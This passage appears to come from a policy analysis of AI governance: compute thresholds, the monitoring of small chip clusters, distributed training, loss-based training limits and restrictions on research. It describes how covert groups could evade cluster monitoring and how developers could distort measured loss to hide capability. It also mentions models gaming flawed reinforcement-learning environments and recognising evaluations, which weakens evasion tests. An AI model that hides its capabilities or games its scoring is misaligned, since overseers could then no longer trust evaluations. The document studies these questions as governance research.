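The other reason is that small clusters are hard to find. The group judges that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate from their size and power use, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Enforcing a 16-chip limit would therefore depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments have little experience monitoring clusters that small. President Biden's executive order, since revoked,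 asked cloud providers to report only clusters above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s.

Tools for checking how chips are used are also at very different stages of development. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers. Counters inside the chips would record operations directly, but by one estimate Ansari cites, they need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years of the research being finished.

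The agreement could adapt to better methods faster than the compute thresholds in current laws can. The head of its technical body could immediately lower the training limits or the cluster size for 30 days, and keeping the change longer would require both leading powers to agree. The agreement would probably need this flexibility. The group set the ban's threshold slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave room for better methods. Within a year, Magic's run of 1.58 × 10^23 operations, about a sixth of the banned amount, matched the pretraining loss of a model that took almost ten times the banned amount.

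### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) starts from the same regime and lists 15 developments that would make it harder or impossible to impose. They fall into four groups: losing track of chips, training limits that stop working, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett rated four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

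Algorithmic progress is in the last group. The paper does not argue for this rating separately, but a comparison with chips suggests the reason. A government that finds a hidden cluster can seize or disconnect it, but nobody can withdraw a published method, and banning further research does not raise the compute requirement again. The rating is less convincing for unpublished methods, because governments could still stop a method from spreading if only a few companies know it.

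Barnett also argues that each efficiency gain makes the existing stock of untracked chips more dangerous. A gain can also lead directly to a dangerous model. Nobody could verify that such a model had been deleted, because developers make many copies of a model's parameters during training, and the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Governments would then have to monitor everyone able to run the model, and running it may take only a few chips.

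Governments may get little warning that monitoring is failing. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a capability fell exactly threefold every year, officials could see the agreement weakening and respond. But they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, about two years of progress in one step. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return before passing it. Both papers come from an institute that favours halting AI development, so their authors have a reason to stress irreversibility. The arithmetic below does not depend on that view.

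### What sixteen chips could train

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. In a year, which has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, 16 of them running at 30 per cent of that speed perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 operations

With today's methods, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy this cluster for about 660 years. To fit the run into one year, methods have to cut the compute needed 660-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is:

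t = ln(660) / ln(r)

This gives about six years for a threefold yearly fall, three and a half for a sixfold fall and just over one and a half for a 60-fold fall. The run then takes another year. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Case | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, one-year run, capability that takes 10^26 operations today | 5.9 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
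| The same, but at half of 8-bit speed and with a two-year run | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 H100s, one-year run, capability that takes 10^25 operations today | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 1,000 H100s, one-year run, capability that takes 10^26 operations today | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |

The last row applies if inspectors can't reliably find clusters smaller than 1,000 chips. If they can't find clusters of 10,000 either, monitoring has already failed for this capability, because 10,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 13 months. Stricter limits gain little time. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to one would delay the capability by two and a half years at the slowest rate, a year and a half at the middle rate and eight months at the fastest. It would also require governments to track individual chips.

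These dates assume that efficiency gains are as large in small runs as in large ones. If the requirement instead falls sixfold a year until it reaches 10^25 operations, threefold a year until 10^24, and 1.9-fold a year after that, the wait for the 16-chip cluster rises from 3.6 to 6.3 years. The 1.9-fold rate is the one that Patel and Han's small experiments imply.

Some capabilities may also require a minimum model size. A run of 1.5 × 10^23 operations is enough to train a model of about 35 billion parameters on 700 billion tokens. That is roughly the size of the largest distilled Qwen model described earlier. If a dangerous capability needs much broader knowledge than a model of this size can hold, better methods may never make it achievable with 16 chips.

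Magic, however, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining loss with about as much compute as sixteen H100s supply in a year, so a small cluster using the same recipe could already do the same.

### Training across many small clusters

Distributed training lets a developer use a lot of compute without a large cluster. Normally, chips that train a model together exchange their results at every step, which requires very fast links. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then exchange only the total change in the parameters, combine these changes and continue from the result.

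A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending it over a 25-gigabit-per-second link takes about a minute. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that exchange results after every step would spend most of their time waiting. If they exchange results every 500 steps, each exchange adds only about 1 per cent to the training time. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, it would add about a third to the training time.

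At today's efficiency, performing 10^26 operations in a year through distributed training would take about 660 clusters of 16 chips, costing about $330 million at 2025 prices. If methods improve sixfold a year, reaching the same capability two years later would take about 18 clusters and $9 million. These estimates ignore any efficiency lost to less frequent exchanges. Distributed training therefore shortens every wait in the table for a group that can afford several sites.

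Such a group would be breaking the proposed agreement, because chips that work together on one job count as one cluster, but it would be hard to find. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might hide it. Governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits, before counting the extra data that training stores. He also proposes steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres, which would leave fewer chips to hide.

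Distributed training also weakens one of the checks inside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues propose connecting some chips with slow cables, so that those chips can run finished models but can't train new ones. They note that this works with 2025 algorithms. The less data chips need to exchange during training, the slower the cables would have to be. Barnett rates progress in distributed training as difficult to reverse, and frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it.

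### Running models for longer

Monitoring can also fail without any large training run, because a limit on training does not count the operations used to let a model reason for longer or to run many copies of it. As estimated in the first section, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so 16 H100s at 30 per cent of top speed could generate about 65,000 tokens a second in theory. Memory speed keeps real systems well below that rate, but even a tenth of it would be enough to run about 200 copies at 30 tokens a second each.

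Barnett argues that this risk is smaller if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference compute, because only large clusters can supply that much and governments would already be watching them. The risk is greater for a model that can do dangerous work at an ordinary speed on a few chips.

Models that speed up AI research are a more immediate concern. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, so it was reasonable to focus on training. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Barnett's definition of dangerous models includes those that can substantially help develop a dangerous successor, so under that definition monitoring may already have to cover how some models are run. Inspectors would then have to judge what a model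 is being asked to do, which is harder than detecting a training run.

A group can also start from a model that someone else trained. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would take 16 H100s about two days, too small a run for the agreement to cover. The agreement allows up to 10^23 operations of further training on an older model, which would take the same chips only eight months. Small clusters are therefore most useful to a group that can download a strong open-weight model.

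### Plan A and the publication of methods

*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, proposes a slowdown called "Plan A" that would let almost everyone see new training methods (reported in Axios' *First look*, 9 July 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China agree to verify each other's AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

On 5 December backslashN questioned whether Plan A could still work after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to the post, Plan A treats publishing methods as safe because authorities would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may already be.

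The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's plan, would put training and experiments into monitored research data centres. Nearly all of their algorithms and code would be public, but the trained parameters would stay inside. The supplement roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, compared with 47 per cent if auditors filtered what left the centres and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and wants independent experts to be able to check claims that a model is safe. It would protect against leaks mainly by limiting how many new methods researchers develop.

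Capability in Plan A would instead grow mainly through added compute. A reply in *Additional Research for Plan A* gives the reason: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent could still be a large number of chips. The median estimate in *Additional Research for Plan A* is that a covert project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection.

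One branch of the Plan A scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under three days. The plan must therefore depend on keeping covert projects behind the open ones, rather than on preventing them from training a model like today's. The open projects in that branch use about 100 million H100-equivalents for research, 200 times as many. If both sides had the same methods and the open projects' compute grew fourfold a year, the covert project would be 3.8 years behind. If the shared methods also became six times as efficient each year, the lag would shrink to 1.7 years, which is a good reason for the plan to slow the development of new methods.

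backslashN therefore misstates the plan's reasoning but identifies a real weakness in it. Another LessWrong user replied that Anthropic's figures make covert projects easier than the plan assumed, because frontier training takes less compute and better methods are easier to find than expected. On that view the slowdown could not last as long. Anthropic's figures support the first point more directly than the second, since the company may have needed a great deal of experiment compute to find its methods.

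Another objection concerns groups with far fewer chips. One commenter on AI Futures Project's plan expects researchers who publish freely to find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. A commenter in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements that work far below frontier compute have been rare. The MIT experiments support this reply, because the two changes behind most of the efficiency gained up to 2023 helped large runs most. But gradual progress would be enough to undermine the monitoring of large clusters. If methods improve by more than about 1.6-fold a year, 16 chips could train a capability that takes 10^26 operations today before 2040, and nearly every published estimate of the rate is higher than that.

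One contributor to the project would restrict the supply of compute instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. For the same 16 chips, gaining that much time would require holding progress to between 1.2-fold and 1.5-fold a year. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow research, but Barnett's catalogue suggests that researchers can find many methods with very little compute.

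Publishing methods is therefore reasonable only while governments can find the smallest cluster that could use them dangerously. At the rates in the table, they could lose that ability within a few years, and nobody could then withdraw the methods. The deal could also collapse for other reasons. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, rates this a bigger risk than covert projects. After a collapse, every country would have the published methods and whatever chips it had accumulated.

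### The frontier moves too

Pilz and colleagues answer much of this with the performance effect, in which better methods also improve the largest developers' models. If methods improve sixfold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold a year from 10^26 operations, the 16-chip cluster can train a model with today's capability after 3.6 years. By then, the leaders' runs will have about 100,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest runs. Defenders could use the leaders' models to find software flaws, screen orders for dangerous materials or trace attackers.

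This does not help under an agreement that stops the largest developers from training stronger models. Their models stop improving while anyone training in secret still benefits from better methods, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. Plan A keeps the monitored projects' lead growing by giving them more compute, but then the world's most capable models also keep improving.

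A large lead in compute can also produce only a modest lead in practice. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute. By that approximation, a model trained with 100,000 times more compute than a small cluster's model would make about a sixth as many errors. This difference matters a great deal in work that requires thousands of correct steps in a row, but much less to an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

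Some defences are slow to put in place even with a better model. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, exploited the delay before users received fixes that already existed. For biological weapons, Scher and colleagues think defence may be infeasible at any reasonable cost, in which case a lead of several years would only postpone the danger. A lead also protects only defenders who can use the leading models. If developers reserve their strongest systems for internal research, a hospital or a small government could face attackers whose models are as good as its own.

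## Can limits be placed on something other than compute?

Compute thresholds and cluster monitoring become less effective each year because developers need less compute to train equally capable models. A limit on results would stop developers from training models beyond an agreed level of capability, however little compute they used. A limit on methods would slow the discovery or spread of efficiency gains. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on results in November 2026, and Barnett's regime for restraining AI includes limits on research.

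### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve to support his proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached that milestone, they would move on to the next limit.

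A loss limit avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. A ban on runs above 10^24 operations would have stopped DeepSeek V4 Pro but allowed the Magic model that matched its pretraining loss. A loss limit would treat the two models alike, whether their developers used more chips, a better network design or better data. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency, which a compute threshold does not measure.

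Loss also remains usable for longer than most benchmarks, which models soon saturate. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Pachocki says models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, he says, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. On the steeper of METR's two lines, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, though that line may reflect a one-off catch-up. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar burst from 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would be unlikely to improve as quickly.

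He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, which makes it hard to choose a limit. In the MIT group's formula, the loss above this floor shrinks slowly as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.093 for modern transformers. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.3, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 4.5 times as much effective compute. If it were 0.6, it would take about 160 times as much. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, as assumed earlier, the first would take about six months and the second about 19. Both floors are invented and the exponent comes from very small models, but the example shows that the same drop in loss can require very different amounts of progress, depending on the floor.

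Comparing loss between companies also takes care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose a passage takes 1,300 tokens with one tokenizer and 1,600 with the other, and two models predict the whole passage equally well. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.73. A limit of 0.76 would then stop one company but not the other, though their models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, as Magic did, removes this difference. OpenAI employees replied that such a correction was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim still objects that rivals have to argue for the correction.

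### Where loss and capability come apart

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing limits on it. One is that reinforcement learning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists his examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

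| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

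Pachocki lists this weakness and wants other measurements alongside loss, so the examples are evidence only against a limit on loss alone. They also come from the period when developers were first adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, which probably makes the mismatch look larger than it usually is. Even so, a regulator who relied on loss in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

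### Making a model look worse than it is

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measured loss. A company facing a loss limit wants its model to score badly, whereas benchmark designers normally worry about inflated scores. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

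*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test. An auditor would notice that, but a smaller distortion would be harder to spot. If the model gives a probability of 10^-20 to a token that makes up one in every thousand test tokens, each occurrence adds about 46 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.046. On METR's steeper line, that hides three and a half months of progress.

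Larsen and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, would have technical auditors read the training code and data. The auditors could also briefly train a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues are less sure what should count as cheating. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead because this improved the model, and a company could make a similar change to its training objective and see its ordinary loss rise. Changing the mix of training data can have the same effect. Raschka describes deciding how much code to include as routine pretraining work, and a model trained on less code would do worse on a test made of code, like OpenAI's, whatever the developer's motive.

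### Would a loss limit make training riskier?

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people did not intend. This training uses environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring program gives full marks to a solution that cheats, the model learns to cheat. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to oaoage, Anthropic describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

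The strength of this objection depends on how much companies would use reinforcement learning without a limit. They were already expanding it very quickly in 2025, so a loss limit might lead to little additional use. But a company that could no longer improve its base model would have more chips and staff available for reinforcement learning, and a stronger reason to use them there.

Larsen and colleagues partly agree with Kaplan. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite a limit on loss. They conclude that a lasting slowdown has to cover more than loss. Kaplan's argument implies that a limit on loss alone could do harm, but Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of establishing a real standard, which developers could later extend to post-training,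 most likely outweighs the risk of crowding out better rules.

### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it will share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators.

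These measures would have caught o3, but each has problems. Developers can manipulate a capability index in either direction, by tuning models to benchmarks or by holding back their scores. Tests of evasion become less reliable if a model recognises that it is being tested, and Pachocki expects this to happen more often as loss falls. The effect of AI on research is the hardest to measure. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, before any judgement about how much of it was due to AI. Depending on the method, a limit set at a doubling would be either far from being reached or already exceeded.

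Loss is still the most precise of the four, which is a good reason to use it as one part of a standard. Its precision would be less useful if companies judged their own compliance, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would judge it. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for every frontier company.

### How an algorithmic overhang builds up

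The more fundamental problem is that a loss limit stops companies from using better methods in large runs but not from discovering them. This creates an overhang, because each new method raises the capability a company could reach if it ignored the limit.

Suppose companies stop at a loss of 0.76 for two years, methods improve sixfold a year, and the largest run a company could afford grows fourfold a year. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration, that ten times more effective compute lowers the loss by 0.05. After two years, the effective compute available for a single run has grown 576-fold:

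(6 × 4)² = 576, and 0.05 × log₁₀(576) ≈ 0.14

The first run after the limit ends could therefore reach a loss of about 0.62 without stopping in Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. If methods had not improved during those two years, the extra chips alone would have lowered the loss to about 0.70.

The limit may even speed up the search for better methods. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this possibility. After two years, a run that reaches 0.76 needs one thirty-sixth as many operations, and companies can use the compute they save for experiments. The falling compute requirement also lets other developers reach 0.76. At sixfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute catches up in about two and a half years, while the leaders stay at 0.76. If it hasn't signed the agreement, it can continue past them.

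Unused methods could cause a sudden jump in capability if a company broke the limit, governments lifted it or thieves took the methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects that theft by China would probably end any slowdown. He prefers a cap on compute, and his second choice is a mandatory delay before companies use a new model. But Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. Companies could move chips back to capability research, and a delay before deployment leaves them with stronger models than the public can see. Larsen and colleagues say a loss limit leaves a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on general capability, because post-training can continue.

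They still support the limit. They argue that an overhang makes the limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or never. In the example above, governments could lower the permitted loss by 0.02 at a time and test the models at each step. That works as long as every company able to jump ahead continues to comply, and the pressure not to comply grows as unused methods accumulate. Stein-Perlman's other objection is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, so the companies might never agree that they had reached the milestone.

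### Restricting the methods

The overhang gives people who favour a slowdown a reason to restrict methods as well as models. Larsen and colleagues would be much more in favour of Pachocki's proposal if it also limited progress in pretraining methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Who would have to obey such restrictions depends on where the next efficiency gains come from.

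| Measure | If a few companies find most gains | If universities and small groups find many of them |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter security | Frontier developers and their contractors | Also start-ups and university groups with a promising result |
| Less publication | The same companies, several of which already withhold methods | Also academics, conferences, journals and websites that host code |
| Legal limits on research | Companies' research staff and their AI agents | Also students, independent researchers and contest entrants |

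Tighter security is the least intrusive of these. It would make theft harder, which matters most for gains that companies keep private. It can't stop rivals from finding the same method on their own. The academic team behind RoseTTAFold needed only hints to reproduce most of AlphaFold 2. If methods improve sixfold a year, a secret that lasts four months is worth a factor of about 1.8 in efficiency, and one that lasts a year is worth a factor of six. While the secret lasts, the gain does not spread to developers below the compute thresholds. Security can't contain a method like Muon, which its inventors published in a blog post.

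Restrictions on publication could cover such methods, but only if somebody recognised their importance in time. Byte-pair encoding was a way to translate rare words, and the transformer paper also reported a translation system. A censor looking for advances in general intelligence would probably have allowed both to be published. Restrictions in the United States alone would also leave many methods public, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of their work. American companies would still learn from Chinese papers, while Chinese companies would learn less from American ones. That might suit a government that wanted to keep its lead, but it would not slow the field much.

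Legal limits on research go furthest, because they would apply even to work that nobody publishes. Barnett would aim them narrowly at research that raises general capability or improves distributed training, so that people could still benefit from AI that is not catastrophically dangerous. He leaves their exact scope open. The boundary is hard to draw because researchers often find general methods while working on specific problems.

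If companies find most of the gains, a government could apply these limits to the same large developers that company-based triggers would cover. Barnett's catalogue supports this approach, since most of its methods came from companies. But Keller Jordan's group could have worked on Muon without any frontier developer's involvement, and a rule for companies with $500 million in revenue would probably not have applied to Magic. Such groups still need a good deal of compute to confirm that an idea works at scale, so a government could restrict large experiments and leave small ones alone. Chip monitoring is much more likely to detect the large runs behind Magic's recipe than a contest entry on eight chips.

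### Could anyone verify a ban?

Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is conceivable because relatively few people can currently advance the frontier. If a government recruited some of them into a secret programme, colleagues and rival intelligence agencies might notice that the recruits had stopped publishing or changed jobs.

The same approach would be much weaker against small groups. Many more people can rent eight chips and try an idea than can design a frontier model, and inspectors would not know whom to interview. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to take part. Barnett thinks research restrictions could fail directly because states refuse international verification, and that any failure would be difficult to reverse.

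The possibility of secret state programmes is a problem even if none exists. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of classified research too, so its rivals can't tell whether it is hiding a programme. Each side then has a reason to continue its own research as insurance. Inspectors who find a chip cluster can at least count the chips, but a few dozen researchers in an office building look like any other staff.

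Limits on research are easier to enforce when few people have the expertise, and automated research would remove that advantage. If AI agents can do the work, a secret programme needs chips and a strong model, but it does not need to recruit well-known scientists, whose absence might be noticed. At $2 per chip-hour, running 16 chips for a year costs about $280,000, enough for about 15 projects like Anthropic's $18,000 supervision experiment, in which Claude agents outperformed two people. This comparison favours the covert group, since it would need a model as good as Claude and the experiment's winning method did not transfer cleanly to large models. Still, governments would have to monitor how people use AI models as well as whom laboratories employ, so a ban on research would depend on control of chips, which better methods are eroding.

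### Costs to science, competition and safety research

Restrictions on methods would harm people far from the AI frontier. Attention, which made the transformer possible, is also part of the protein-structure models AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold. A student who could not publish a faster way to train networks would lose much of the point of an academic career, and biologists would get the method later or not at all. In the United States, a publication ban would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

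Secrecy also favours the companies that already have the best methods. Their rivals would have to rediscover each gain, and small companies have the least compute to do it with. David Sacks made a similar complaint about lower compute thresholds. Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and therefore wants international verification. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly worries that halting AI progress would be a blunder if a country later resumed from a worse position. He is more open to "pacing", meaning choosing how fast development proceeds, but warns that nobody has agreed how it would work and that, without agreement, policymakers may adopt a flawed version.

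Bans and secrecy can both hinder safety research. A broad ban would stop some of it, because some safety work produces methods that make models more capable. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train models on people's preferences, partly for safety reasons, and it later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Outside experts also need to know how a company trains its models in order to check claims that they are safe. The AI Futures Project's transparency plan accepts more leakage of information about training methods for this reason, and METR ran into this problem when Anthropic redacted its assessment.
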